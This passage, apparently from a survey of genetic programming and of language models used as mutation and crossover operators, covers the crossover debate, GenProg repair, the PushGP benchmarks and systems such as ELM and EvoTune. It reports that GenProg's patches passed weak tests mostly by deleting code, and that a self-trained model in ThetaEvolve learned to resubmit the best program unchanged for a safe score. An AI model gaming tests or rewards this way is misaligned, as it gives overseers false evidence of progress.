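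*Subtree Crossover* (Angeline, 1997) applied the test to GP by taking the donated branch from a randomly generated tree instead of a second parent in the population. Angeline tried two versions of this on three problems, including predicting sunspots and telling apart two interlocking spirals. Both did as well as ordinary subtree crossover or better. Angeline concluded that the building block hypothesis does not describe subtree crossover, which is more like a macromutation that can only use code already in the population.

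That restriction can make a search fail. Langdon describes a search for the largest number that can be built from +, × and 0.5 within a limit on tree depth. At first + looks better, since 0.5 + 0.5 is 1 and 0.5 × 0.5 is only 0.25, so selection removes × from the population. Large trees need × near the top, and crossover can bring it there only from a program that still has one. In the failed runs, × had become rare near the top early on. Inserting random branches would keep supplying it. GP still did exponentially better than random search on this problem.

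Angeline kept all the other settings fixed, which is a weakness, since settings that suit one operator may handicap the other.

### Crossover against mutation

Luke and Spector (1998), in *A Revised Comparison of Crossover and Mutation in Genetic Programming*, compared the two operators on four problems under a wide range of settings. They redid their study from the year before, which had statistical flaws, with three times as much data. Crossover had some advantage with the right settings, mainly larger populations, but the difference was surprisingly small.

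White and Poulding (2009), in *A Rigorous Evaluation of Crossover and Mutation in Genetic Programming*, tuned the two operators separately before comparing them. For each of six standard problems, they tried every combination of three values per setting, 19,683 for crossover and 59,049 for mutation, and fitted a model to estimate the best settings. Each run used about 52,500 program evaluations. They then ran each tuned version 500 times per problem.

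Crossover was clearly better on two problems. On the formula x⁴ + x³ + x² + x, a randomly chosen crossover run had a 76% chance of beating a randomly chosen mutation run, counting a tie as half a win. On a logic problem with 11 inputs, the chance was 94%. On the other four problems, including the ant, the chance was between 49% and 59%, a difference White and Poulding considered too small to matter.

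Even this comparison may slightly underrate mutation. The new branches all had a fixed depth, and on five of the six problems the best tournament size found for mutation was the largest allowed, so better settings may lie outside the range tested.

Searches without crossover also did well elsewhere. Chellapilla (1997), in *Evolving Computer Programs without Subtree Crossover*, used six kinds of mutation, and Poli and colleagues report that this combination beat earlier GP results on four simple problems. Langdon collected figures for the ant, in terms of how many programs a method has to test to be nearly certain of finding a solution:

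| Method | Programs tested |
|---|---|
| Random programs, generated the way Koza's GP creates its first population | 15,000,000 |
| Koza's GP, mostly crossover | 450,000 |
| GP with subtree mutation | 426,000 |
| Random programs of exactly 18 nodes | 400,000 |
| Hill climbing, with new branches of about the same size as the old | 186,000 |
| Chellapilla's search, with limits on program size | 136,000 |

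On one problem, which was easy but a standard benchmark for years, guessing programs of the right length did slightly better than Koza's genetic programming.

Crossover seems to be a decent way to make large random changes to a program, with an advantage on some problems. The evidence that it routinely builds programs out of good parts is weak.

### Locality

One obvious improvement is to make smaller changes. An operator has high locality if small edits to a program change its behaviour only slightly, so that the score can guide the search. Grammatical evolution can have very low locality because changing one integer can scramble the rest of the program.

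Subtree crossover can move a branch from the bottom of one tree to the top of another. In biological crossover, a gene normally stays in about the same position. Poli and colleagues describe several operators that imitate this. One-point crossover lines up the two trees from the root, finds the region where their shapes match, and cuts both trees at the same place within it. Size-fair crossover instead limits the size of the inserted branch relative to the one it replaces.

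These operators control where the code goes and how much of it moves, but neither is a good guide to what the code does. In parent A, changing the + to a − has no effect, while changing it to a × wipes out the whole result, even though both edits are as small as possible.

### Choosing edits by their outputs

Semantic operators deal with behaviour directly. The simplest kind runs the child, compares its outputs with the parent's, and tries again if they are identical. This would reject five of the 21 possible crossovers above. The check keeps the search from filling up with programs that are written differently but behave the same, though the remaining edits are still random.

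Geometric semantic crossover combines whole programs so that the effect on the outputs is predictable. The simplest version averages the two parents. The average of parent A and parent B is (x² + 1 − x)/2, with an error of 18.34, lower than either parent's. Improving on both parents was partly luck, but the error of an average can never be higher than the average of the parents' errors, here 21.5. The matching mutation adds a small multiple of the difference between two random programs, such as 0.1·(r₁ − r₂). If r₁ and r₂ always return values between 0 and 1, no output can change by more than 0.1, so the mutation has high locality by construction.

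Averaging has two drawbacks. It can't go beyond the values that the population already produces. At x = 1 the target is 3, but parent A gives 1 and parent B gives 0, so averaging them can never produce 3. Programs also grow quickly, because each child contains both parents in full. If programs start with seven nodes and every generation averages two parents of equal size, a program has more than 12 million nodes after 20 generations. Software can store links to the parents instead of copies, but the final formula is still unreadable.

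Another approach works backwards from the target to find what a branch should return. Suppose we cut 0·x out of parent A, which leaves x·x plus a gap. At x = 0.5 the target is 1.75 and x·x is 0.25, so the missing branch has to return 1.5. Doing this for all 21 points gives a list of required values, and the computer can look for a small piece of code that produces them. Here x + 1 produces them, so one edit solves the problem. If the gap is under a multiplication by zero, no value will help, and the computer has to cut somewhere else.

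All this needs a known correct output for each test. For the ant, or for a program that someone wants to run faster, the evaluator returns a score, with no list of right answers to work back from.

### Learning where to edit

Nordin, Francone and Banzhaf (1996), in *Explicitly Defined Introns and Destructive Crossover in Genetic Programming*, let the search adjust where crossover cuts a program. They put markers between pieces of code. The markers do nothing when the program runs, but they change the probability of a cut there. Children inherit the markers, so those that protect useful code can spread along with it. Nordin and colleagues report that this can improve fitness, performance on new data and computing time.

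Probabilistic model-building GP replaces crossover and mutation with a statistical model of what good programs look like, and samples new programs from that model. In the simplest version, the model is a table with the probability of each symbol at each position in the program tree. The computer samples a population from the table, scores each program, raises the probabilities of the symbols that the best programs have at each position, and repeats.

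Such a table doesn't capture how the parts of a program depend on each other. Suppose the best programs are x + 1 and 1 + x, in equal numbers. The table then has a + at the top and an even chance of x or 1 on each side. Since the computer fills in the two sides independently, half of the new programs will be x + x or 1 + 1, neither of which was among the best. A better model makes each choice depend on the symbols around it, but this takes more data. With four functions and two leaves, a position needs five independent probabilities, or 20 if they depend on which function is directly above.

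Some systems attach the probabilities to a grammar instead. In the small grammar from the previous section, deriving y × x expands E three times, once into an operation and twice into a variable. A model trained on that program alone would turn E into a variable two times out of three. Because the same probabilities apply wherever E appears, the model can reuse what it has learned anywhere in a program, but it can't learn that × belongs at the top and + further down unless the designer adds separate symbols for those places.

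Probabilistic GP models are the closest classical relatives of a language-model operator, which also samples new code from a learned distribution. The main difference is that a probabilistic GP model usually starts untrained and learns only from the programs in its own run, whereas a language model has already been trained on a huge amount of human-written code.

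## What genetic programming achieved and where it stalled

Despite the doubts about its operators, GP produced many useful results. It did best at designing things that a simulator can score by degrees, such as electrical circuits. It did much worse at writing ordinary software, where a nearly correct program still fails.

### Human-competitive designs

Koza (2008), in *Human-competitive machine invention by means of genetic programming*, described GP as an "automated invention machine" that now routinely matched human designers. Two years later Koza (2010), in *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, listed 76 examples. To get on the list, a result has to meet only one of eight criteria:

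- It matches or improves on an invention that someone patented, or would qualify for a patent today.
- It equals or beats a result that a peer-reviewed journal once accepted as new science.
- It equals or beats an entry in an archive that a recognised panel of experts maintains.
- It deserves publication as new science, regardless of how it came about.
- It equals or beats the latest human solution to an old problem on which people had made steady progress.
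- It equals or beats something that counted as an achievement when people first discovered it.
- It solves a problem of indisputable difficulty.
- It wins, or holds its own in, a regulated contest against people or programs written by people.

These standards differ widely. One entry is a quantum algorithm better than any published before it. Another is a soccer-playing program that finished mid-table among 34 human-written programs at RoboCup 1998. A third is a re-creation of a filter circuit from a 1917 patent.

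Genetic programming worked at its best in circuit design. Each program in the population was a set of instructions for building a circuit from a simple start, such as a single wire. The instructions added components or split connections, and a simulator then measured what the circuit did to a signal. In one run the goal was a lowpass filter, which lets low frequencies through and blocks high ones. The best circuit in the first, random generation had one working part, a capacitor that filtered the signal a little. The final circuit was a ladder of seven capacitors and seven inductors, and it infringed a 1917 patent.

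Minsky's mesa phenomenon is much less of a problem in filter design, because adding a single capacitor improves the filter and adding a second rung to the ladder improves it further.

The designers didn't need to put much expertise into the vocabulary. For lenses, it was essentially one function, which adds a surface and a material at some distance from the last surface, and the knowledge of optics was in the simulator.

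Koza also checked whether GP was only re-creating known designs. His team gave it six circuit problems and six lens problems that already had patented solutions. In each set, only one of the six evolved designs infringed the patent. The others either used the same principle in a different structure or solved the problem in a new way.

These results took a lot of computing. Koza's group produced 28 of them between 1987 and 2002, on five successive computer systems. The first system produced none, while the last, a cluster of 1,000 Pentium II machines, was 13,900 times faster and produced 12. An unusually long run of almost 29 days on that cluster led to two inventions in automatic control that earned a US patent in 2005. Koza expected a steady flow of more impressive results as computers got faster.

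The list is good evidence that GP can produce useful designs, but weak evidence that it does so routinely, because it contains only successes and leaves out how many searches failed.

### Rules for packing and scheduling

GP researchers have also evolved heuristics, which are quick rules for problems too slow to solve exactly. In bin packing, items arrive one at a time and have to go into as few bins as possible. The designer writes the main loop, which scores every bin with enough room and puts the item in the one with the highest score. GP evolves only the scoring formula, from inputs such as the item's size, the bin's capacity and how full the bin is.

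Suppose two bins of capacity 10 hold 4 and 6, and items of size 3 and 6 arrive in that order. If the score is how full the bin is, the 3 goes into the fuller bin, making 9, and the 6 then fits exactly into the other. If the score is the amount of free space, the 3 goes into the emptier bin, making 7, and the 6 then needs a third bin.

In 2006 Edmund Burke, Matthew Hyde and Graham Kendall evolved a formula of this general kind, which decided for each bin in turn whether to accept the item. Their best programs did respectably, but they behaved like "first fit", a rule people already had, which puts each item in the first bin with room.

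Scheduling works in much the same way, with a formula that decides which waiting job a machine should do next. If the designer supplies only the length of each job and not its deadline, no formula can distinguish an urgent long job from a long job that can wait.

Good primitives make the search small enough to succeed, but they contain much of the designer's understanding of the problem. The loop, which GP doesn't change, contains more of it. For example, an evolved packing formula can't move an item that is already in a bin, because the designer's loop doesn't allow it.

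### Learning algorithms from arithmetic

In AutoML-Zero, published in 2020, Esteban Real and colleagues at Google tried to evolve whole machine learning algorithms with as little built-in human knowledge as possible. They started from about 65 basic mathematical operations, such as adding numbers or multiplying a matrix by a vector. Each program has three parts, all empty at first, which set up the memory, make a prediction, and learn from the correct answer. The search uses no crossover. Its mutations insert or delete an instruction, change one of an instruction's arguments, or rewrite a whole part at random.

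On simple artificial tasks, the search rediscovered small neural networks and backpropagation, the standard way to train them. Real's group then ran it on pairs of categories from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images. The best evolved algorithm classified about 84% of the images correctly, against 82% for a standard two-layer network. It also used techniques that researchers had already invented, such as averaging the weights during training.

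It is impressive that this worked, since good algorithms could be as rare as one in 10¹² candidates. But the search needed very small tasks so that it could test candidates quickly, and it mostly found what the field already knew. The designers still chose the three-part structure and the operations.

### Repairing existing software

Evolving a large program from scratch is impractical, but an existing program with a bug is already almost right. GenProg repairs C programs by searching for a small change that fixes the bug. In *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (2012), Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues tested it on 105 bugs from eight open-source projects totaling 5.1 million lines of code.

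GenProg needs a set of tests that the program already passes and at least one that it fails because of the bug. Each member of the population is a patch, meaning a list of edits, so the computer doesn't have to store millions of unchanged lines again and again. The search works as follows:

1. It finds the statements that run during the failing tests. A statement that runs only in failing tests is ten times as likely to be edited as one that also runs in passing tests.
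2. Mutation picks one of these statements and deletes it, inserts another statement before it, or replaces it. New statements always come from elsewhere in the same program, and their variables must exist at the new location.
3. Crossover joins the edits of two patches into one list and drops each edit with a probability of one half.
4. The evaluator runs the patched program on all the failing tests and a random 10% of the others. Each originally failing test counts double. Patches with a perfect score then face the full set of tests.

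The restriction on variables reduced the share of patched programs that failed to compile from 32% in an earlier version to under 10%. Le Goues and colleagues ran ten searches in parallel for each bug, each with 40 patches and a limit of ten generations or 12 hours.

GenProg's developers reported fixes for 55 of 105 bugs. The experiment cost $403 in rented computing, or $7.32 per fix, and a successful repair took 96 minutes on average. They compared this cost with the roughly $17 that one company had paid outside programmers for each non-trivial fix. GenProg also won a bronze award for human-competitive results in 2012, according to SIGEVO's *Scalable Human Competitive Software Repair*.

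Three years later Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, examined each patch. For 37 of the 55 bugs, no patch produced the correct output even on the test inputs. The test scripts were at fault, as many never checked the program's output. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 scripts checked only whether the program exited without reporting an error. For the language PHP, the patched version of PHP also ran the checking script, so a patch could pass by crashing that script.

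Of the 414 patches, 110 passed the tests, and 104 of those had the same effect as deleting a piece of the program or making a function return early. The patches correctly fixed only two of the 105 bugs.

Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. They also checked two other repair systems: RSRepair, which searches at random, and AE, which tries to avoid testing equivalent patches twice.

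| System | Bugs with a reported fix | Bugs with a patch that really passes the tests | Bugs with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | | 27 | 3 |

Kali, which only removes functionality, did at least as well as the others. It also correctly fixed both of the bugs that GenProg had fixed, so neither bug needed more than a deletion.

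Deleting code can pass the tests because they don't check everything the program should do. Suppose a program passes 100 tests and fails the only test that uses some feature. With GenProg's weights, the unpatched program scores 100 and a correct fix scores 102. Removing the feature may also score 102, if the failing test then gets an acceptable result, and that edit is far easier to find. One of the deletions in libtiff removed a faulty check for integer overflow, which reopened a security hole. Another patch left the compression tool gzip unable to decompress ordinary files.

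The example also shows why evolution had little information to guide it. Half of a correct fix still scores 100, the same as no fix, so selection can't favour it. RSRepair, which uses no selection, reportedly found patches faster than GenProg.

Better tests ruled out GenProg's bad patches but did not lead it to correct ones. When Qi and colleagues corrected the scripts and added tests that exposed the bad patches, GenProg found 13 new patches for two bugs, all of them wrong. After they added tests that exposed those too, it found no patches.

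In GenProg's defense, 36 of the 105 "bugs" it was tested on were deliberate changes to what a program does, which no repair system could be expected to guess. Le Goues and colleagues had also said that they hadn't inspected every patch by hand. Still, the headline figure was badly wrong. In any search of this kind, tests that are good enough for human programmers can be much too weak as a fitness function, because a programmer knows that a compression tool should still decompress files even if no test checks for it.

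### Textbook exercises

For a long time GP had no common set of ordinary programming problems. *General Program Synthesis Benchmark Suite* (Helmuth and Spector, 2015), now known as PSB1, collected 29 from introductory programming courses. *PSB2* (Helmuth and Kelly, 2021) added 25 harder ones from coding websites and homework. The search gets only examples of inputs and correct outputs, usually 100 to 200 of them, and never sees a description of the task. A run succeeds only if it produces a program that gets all of these right, plus typically 1,000 to 2,000 examples not used in the search.

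Both papers tested PushGP, which evolves programs in Push. On PSB2 each run had a budget of 60 million program executions, which is enough to test 300,000 programs on 200 examples each. These are some of the results, with 100 runs per task:

| Task | Suite | Successful runs | Instructions in the shortest solution found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a whole number and a decimal | PSB1 | 98 | 5 |
| Find the median of three numbers | PSB1 | 45 | 10 |
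| Turn a mark into a letter grade | PSB1 | 4 | 52 |
| Translate text into pig Latin | PSB1 | 0 | |
| Return the middle character or two of a text | PSB2 | 57 | 10 |
| Fizz Buzz | PSB2 | 25 | 19 |
| Find the greatest common divisor | PSB2 | 8 | 19 |
| Reverse every word of five or more letters | PSB2 | 0 | |

A Fizz Buzz program outputs "Fizz" if a number is divisible by 3, "Buzz" if it is divisible by 5, "FizzBuzz" if it is divisible by both, and otherwise the number itself. People use the problem to check whether a job applicant can program at all. PushGP failed three times out of four, even though its vocabulary included the three words and the numbers 3 and 5. Going by the average time per generation, a full run takes about 23 hours.

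PushGP solved 22 of the 29 problems in PSB1 at least once, and 13 of the 25 in PSB2. The PSB2 figure is lower partly because Helmuth and Kelly left out every problem that PushGP solved more than 60% of the time.

The best result on PSB1 also rose from 22 problems solved in 2015 to 25 in 2021, and the average success rate rose from 23% to 42%. Much depended on how parents were selected. PushGP solved only 13 problems with ordinary tournaments and 22 with lexicase selection, which compares parents on one test case at a time instead of on their total score. The PSB2 runs used no crossover and produced every child by a mutation that adds and deletes instructions at random. This fits the weak evidence for crossover in the previous section.

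Weak tests caused trouble here too, especially on tasks with a yes-or-no answer, where a program can easily be right for the wrong reasons. One such task was to decide whether one word contains all the letters of another. In the 2015 experiments, 14 runs produced a program that got every training example right, but all 14 programs failed on new examples.

### Against code-writing language models

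Language models can write programs from a description, and researchers soon compared them with GP. Sobania and colleagues compared GP with GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, in *Choose Your Programming Copilot* (2021) and again in 2024. According to *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis* (Hernandez, Saini and colleagues, 2025), the two solved a similar number of benchmark problems in these studies, but Copilot succeeded more reliably. Its programs were also easier to use, whereas nobody uses Push for real software.

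Hernandez and colleagues thought the comparison was unfair because Copilot had a description of each task, while GP had only examples. A description such as "Return the middle character" contains most of the solution. In an earlier study, they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o only the examples, and GP solved more PSB2 problems than GPT-4o did. GPT-4o did best on problems that are common online.

A 2025 paper compared PushGP with GPT-4o, which was given the examples, the description, or both, with 100 attempts per task. No method won on every task. PushGP and GPT-4o with both the examples and the description solved 23 of the 25 problems between them, including several that only one of the two could solve.

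This setup also favored GP in one respect, because each PushGP run could execute programs 60 million times, while GPT-4o had a single attempt and could not run its code. But GPT-4o had already gone through a very expensive training run.

These comparisons are now out of date. As of December 2026, the strongest models work as agents that run their code, read the errors and try again, and they often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Classical GP is now a poor choice for writing a general-purpose program if the user can describe what the program should do.

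### Why it stalled

The programs GP evolved for ordinary programming tasks were never very long. Across both benchmark suites, the shortest solution it found to each solved problem has at most 52 instructions. Researchers have offered three main explanations for this limit.

The first difficulty is choosing the vocabulary, the instructions and constants that programs can use. A small vocabulary makes many programs impossible to write, while a large one gives the search too many options. Helmuth and Kelly gave PushGP 118 instructions and constants for Fizz Buzz. That allows about 10³⁹ programs of 19 instructions, and a run tests at most 300,000 programs. Many different programs solve the problem, and selection narrows the search, but each extra instruction that a solution needs still makes it much harder to find.

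Evaluation is also slow. Koza reports that simulators used most of the computing time behind the human-competitive results, and GenProg had to skip 90% of the passing tests to keep its searches manageable. Faster computers help, but they don't fix a score that gives no credit for partial progress. Even 1,000 times as many programs would be a small fraction of 10³⁹.

Classical GP also has no built-in knowledge of how people write code. Each run has to discover from scratch that a loop usually needs a counter, and none of this carries over to the next run. GenProg partly avoided the problem by reusing statements from the program it was repairing. Prophet, a later repair system, learned what a good fix tends to look like from a large database of human patches. Qi and colleagues report that Prophet correctly fixed 14 of 105 bugs, while GenProg correctly fixed two of the same 105. Some of that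 improvement probably came from a wider choice of edits, since GenProg's edits could rarely express a correct fix.

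## Language models as mutation and crossover operators

A language model trained on public code has the kind of knowledge that Prophet learned from human patches, but much more of it. In 2022 and 2023 two groups used such models as variation operators, one for mutation and the other for crossover. Their models were tiny by 2026 standards, so the results are mostly of historical interest, but later systems still build on both ideas.

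### One mutation, step by step

Programmers who share code usually record each change in a version control system. The record contains a diff, which lists the lines removed and added, and a commit message, which briefly describes the change. A diff model is a language model trained on many such records to predict the diff from a file and a commit message. *Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) used a diff model with 300 million parameters as its mutation operator.

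In one of their tests, the parent is a Python function that should return 1 if an odd number of its four input bits are 1. Lehman and colleagues planted up to five bugs in it. Here it is with all five and a shortened description:

```
def parity(b1,b2,b3,b4):
    """Return 0 for even parity, 1 for odd"""
    bit_sum = sum([c1,c2,c3,c4])
    return bit_sum % 3
```

The system gives the model this file and a commit message, in this case "Fixed bugs." The model then writes a diff, one token at a time. A diff that repairs everything would look like this:

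```
-    bit_sum = sum([c1,c2,c3,c4])
-    return bit_sum % 3
+    bit_sum = sum([b1,b2,b3,b4])
+    return bit_sum % 2
```

The computer applies the diff to the file. This fails if the lines to remove don't match any lines in the file. If it succeeds, the evaluator runs the new program and scores it.

A random operator has to find each of these repairs separately, but the model can make them all together because each token it writes depends on the ones before it. Once it has written b1, the obvious next name is b2.

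### Planted bugs

Lehman and colleagues compared the diff model with a simple GP mutation operator, giving each many attempts to fix the function in a single mutation. The GP operator could only swap one node of a program tree for another, which is all these bugs require, and the researchers tuned its mutation rate by hand. Its success rate still fell exponentially as they added bugs, and it never fixed all five in 100,000 attempts.

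If a random mutation had an independent 1 in 50 chance of fixing each bug, it would fix all five about once in 312 million attempts. The diff model's success rate fell only when the fifth bug was added, and it still fixed all five in some attempts. The fifth bug was a wrong number, a different kind of error from the other four, which were wrong names.

The second test was a quadratic formula in which Lehman and colleagues changed one or both plus signs to minus signs. The GP operator did much worse with two bugs than with one, while the diff model did equally well in both cases.

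The comparison favors the model in some ways. Parity is a common exercise, and the model was given the function's description and an instruction to fix bugs, neither of which GP can use. The test also measures how well an operator repairs damage to a familiar program, which is easier than improving a program when nobody knows the answer. Still, the test shows that a model can make several changes that only work together, which random mutation almost never does.

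Lehman and colleagues also tried larger general-purpose models from OpenAI, giving them either an editing instruction or a carefully written prompt. These models did better than the diff model, so a good mutation operator didn't require training a special model.

### Walking robots

The main experiment used Sodarace, a simulation of two-dimensional robots made of point masses and springs. Some springs oscillate, which makes the robot move. Each program in the search is a Python function that builds one robot, and its fitness is the distance the robot travels in a fixed time. The model's training data contained no Sodarace programs.

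The searches began from four simple hand-written seed programs. The simplest builds a square of four masses with a fifth in the middle. A MAP-Elites grid sorted the robots by height, width and mass, with 12 ranges for each, or 1,728 cells in total. For each mutation, the system picked one of three vague commit messages at random, such as "Small change to make_walker function." Each seed got three runs, and each run tested 1,024,000 programs.

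The search found robots for nearly every cell from most seeds. It was slower from the square seed, because heavy robots need many connected squares, and the search first had to find programs with loops or repeated function calls. The seed that arranged its masses in a circle produced the best robots on average, but many of them moved chaotically in ways that seemed to work only on flat ground. Lehman and colleagues therefore left the programs evolved from that seed out of the later stages.

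They then trained the diff model further on the diffs accepted into the grid. The retrained model filled more cells with better robots, and more of its diffs produced programs that ran. In preliminary tests, further rounds of training gave smaller and smaller gains.

From nine runs with the retrained model, the researchers collected every program that had entered the grid and whose robot went at least half as far as the best one for its cell. This gave them about 280,000 programs, or 95,000 with a stricter cutoff of 80%. If these runs were as long as the first ones, the model proposed about 9.2 million programs, so roughly 3% met the looser cutoff and 1% the stricter one. A larger share could walk at all, since a program was counted only if it beat the robot already in its cell.

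Lehman and colleagues didn't run a Sodarace search with random edits, so the experiment can't show how much the model improved on classical mutation there.

The last step was to produce a model that designs a robot for a given terrain. The researchers trained language models on the collected programs, gave them an extra input that describes the terrain, and rewarded them for the distance each robot travelled. On small sets of very different terrains, such as a wall on the left, a wall on the right and a low tunnel, the models learned to produce a different working robot for each. This training was unstable and sometimes failed. When the terrain was a tunnel of varying height, the models always produced the same robot, which couldn't get through all the tunnels.

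### Crossover by continuing a list

*Language Model Crossover* (Meyerson, Nelson and colleagues, 2023) uses pretrained language models with no extra training. The system picks a few parents at random and writes them one after another in a prompt. Because the model has learned to continue text, it tends to add more items of the same kind. The system splits the output into separate items and keeps the valid ones as children.

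In one test the items were formulas to fit a data set. The prompt began with a line announcing ten formulas and then listed only seven, which left the model to write three more. One of its formulas was 1.5·sin(2.1x₁)·cos(0.5x₂)·exp(x₁) + 5.5. Most of its pieces appear in the parents:

| Piece of the child | Parent that contains it |
|---|---|
| 1.5 and exp(x₁) | 1.5·exp(x₁) + 5.0·cos(x₁) |
| sin(2.1x₁) | sin(2.1x₁)·cos(0.9x₂) + 6.5 |
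| cos(0.5x₂) | sin(1.5x₁)·cos(0.5x₂) |
| + 5.5 | none |

Subtree crossover could not have done this in one step, because it takes one branch from one other parent and cannot create a new constant. After the third formula, the model wrote an irrelevant answer about code, which the system threw away.

### Why this resembles a learned model of the parents

Meyerson and colleagues argue that a language model continuing a list does much the same thing as the probabilistic models of programs described earlier.

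Strings of bits make the comparison easy to check. Suppose the parents are 110100, 100101, 110000 and 010101. Three of the four start with a 1, so the simplest probabilistic model starts a child with a 1 three times out of four. It always puts a 0 in the third place, where every parent has a 0. For a language model, we can put the four strings in a prompt and read off the probability of a 1 before it writes each bit. Meyerson and colleagues did this for many random sets of six-bit parents and found that the two models' probabilities got closer as the number of parents grew.

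The language model can also avoid mismatched children such as x + x, which the simplest probabilistic model produced from the parents x + 1 and 1 + x. Once it has written "x +", it can make 1 more likely than x.

A language model used for crossover is sensitive to the order of the parents, unlike the simplest probabilistic model. When Meyerson and colleagues sorted parents from the fewest 1s to the most, the children tended to have more 1s, apparently because the model continued the trend. They shuffled the parents in their main experiments. *Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery* (2026) calls methods that search with an explicit probabilistic model still relatively underexplored for algorithm discovery.

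### Results across domains

Meyerson and colleagues tested the operator on five kinds of text:

| What evolved | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strings of ten bits, with as many 1s as possible | Ordinary crossover with some mutation | Found the best string in 16 of 20 runs, against 20 of 20 |
| Formulas fitted to 5,300 data points | gplearn, a popular GP tool | Similar accuracy or slightly better, with smaller formulas |
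| Gloomy quotations, made more positive with little change | Sampling 2,500 variants of the originals without evolution | Better on all three quotations |
| Prompts for an image generator, to get the reddest, greenest or bluest picture | Ordinary crossover on the text | Clearly better, but only with an opening line that described the task |
| Sodarace programs | Different numbers of parents and sizes of model | More parents and larger models filled more cells |

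The operator's main advantage is that it works on all of these with almost no adaptation. It wasn't always better than a simple operator, and it needed much more computation, with the search for formulas taking about 100 hours on a graphics processor. In the image experiment, some of the benefit came from telling the model what the task was. Without the opening line that did this, the model did about as well as cutting and splicing the prompts at random.

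The number of parents in the prompt matters because the model has to infer from them what kind of thing to write. With six-bit strings, nearly all the children were valid once the prompt held enough parents. Four parents gave the most new strings, and with five the model copied a parent more often. In Sodarace, three parents worked better than one. When the prompt contained a single program and did not end with the first line of a new function, the model produced no valid programs.

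Larger models produced more valid and more varied children, both for Sodarace and for nine-bit strings, where the models ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A model trained on scientific papers also did much better on the formulas than a general model of about the same size.

### Training the operator during the search

In most systems the model stays the same throughout the search, and good programs influence its output only while they are in its prompts. Lehman and colleagues retrained their model once, between runs. *Algorithm Discovery with LLMs* (Surina, Mansouri and colleagues, 2025) describes EvoTune, a system that retrains the model regularly during the search.

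EvoTune alternates between searching and training. In the search phase, each prompt contains two earlier programs with their scores, and the model writes several new ones. If it writes eight and six run, the system splits those six into a better half and a worse half and pairs programs from the two halves at random. It also pairs the two broken programs with working ones, then drops pairs whose better program scores too low. Direct preference optimization then trains the model to make the better program in each remaining pair more probable relative to the worse one.

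Training a model on good programs could easily make it write the same one again and again. EvoTune therefore penalises the model for drifting from its original version, and the penalty is largest when the model stops producing outputs the original would have written. Each round of training also restarts from the original model and uses good programs from the whole search, including the early ones. In a test on one task, EvoTune's penalty gave better programs and a wider range of scores than the usual penalty.

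Surina and colleagues used three small models and three problems. In bin packing, the model writes the formula that scores each bin, as in the earlier GP work. For the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, it writes a function that guides an existing search method. In flatpack, it writes code that decides where to place blocks on a grid. The table gives the average shortfall from the optimum on new test problems for the 50 best programs out of 22,400. Results are averaged over ten runs.

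| Model | Operator | Bin packing | Travelling salesman | Flatpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | fixed | 3.77 | 2.572 | 0.148 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | trained | 3.21 | 2.566 | 0.126 |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | fixed | 3.19 | 2.611 | 0.131 |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | trained | 2.80 | 2.575 | 0.121 |
| Granite 3.1 2B | fixed | 2.97 | 2.548 | 0.118 |
| Granite 3.1 2B | trained | 2.82 | 2.534 | 0.113 |

Training helped in all nine cases, though the gains on the travelling salesman problem were tiny. Choosing a better model often helped more. Granite without training beat Llama with training on all three problems. The comparison gives both versions the same number of programs but doesn't count the computation used for training. Surina and colleagues add that training nearly always raised the average score, but that improving the best programs, which are the ones a search needs, took careful tuning.

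*ThetaEvolve* trains the model after every round of 512 new programs with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more probable. One task was to pack 26 circles into a square so that their radii add up to as much as possible. With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, the average best result over three runs was 2.35 after 200 rounds with training, and only 2.10 after 600 rounds without. With a model of 8 billion parameters, the results with and without training differed only in the fifth decimal place, and both slightly beat AlphaEvolve's result of 2.63586.

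The ThetaEvolve experiments also tested what the model had learned. Rewarding it only for correctly formatted edits did not help, so the gain came from more than better formatting. Training a model that always started from the same initial program did worse than evolution with no training, since good solutions were too many steps away to reach in one attempt. The researchers then gave a model trained on circle packing other mathematical problems, without further training. On average it did better than the original model, and it often did as well as models trained on those problems. This suggests that it learned something general about improving programs, though the evidence comes from one small model and a few tasks.

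A model trained on its own successes can learn to return the current best program unchanged, because that is a safe way to get a good score. To discourage this, ThetaEvolve gives a negative score to any program that is already in its database.

Chen and Cheng (2026), in *GAE*, update their model after every group of eight candidates and add a second learned component that suggests what kind of edit to make. On finding an oscillator's equation, their average error after 150 iterations was about a thousandth of OpenEvolve's with the same model and no training. But they ran OpenEvolve only once, and a GAE iteration tests eight candidates while OpenEvolve's standard loop makes one. They also changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show how much the training contributed. Another system, TTT-Discover, also adapts a model's weights to a single problem, according to *New Bounds for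 Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026).

### Knowledge gained and control lost

A pretrained model has knowledge of ordinary code that classical GP lacks. Lehman and colleagues tested whether this knowledge transfers to an unfamiliar domain. They trained two models on the same Sodarace robot programs, one already pretrained on ordinary code and one starting from scratch. The pretrained model was clearly better at completing programs it had not seen.

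The model also removes the need for a special representation in which every edited program runs, so the search can work on ordinary Python, with no fixed list of instructions. Representation still matters because the model edits some kinds of code better than others. Lehman and colleagues found that their model made more useful changes when programs built robots through a small class with methods for adding parts than when they filled in a raw data structure, because the class looked more like normal Python.

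A designer who uses a language model as the operator gives up guarantees that classical operators provide. Koza's crossover always produces a program that runs, whereas only about 30% of the Sodarace programs from Meyerson's largest model were valid. Language models can also insert meaningless text, such as the comment "acrylic of current (m)" in one of Lehman's evolved robots. When a classical operator works badly, the designer can usually find the cause in its rules, but a language model has no such rules to inspect.

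The training data now limit what the search is likely to find, as the list of instructions did in classical GP. Meyerson and colleagues expect poor results on text unlike anything in the model's training data, such as code in a very new programming language. Conversely, a model could reproduce a famous equation from its training data without any search, so they chose a data set with no known formula.

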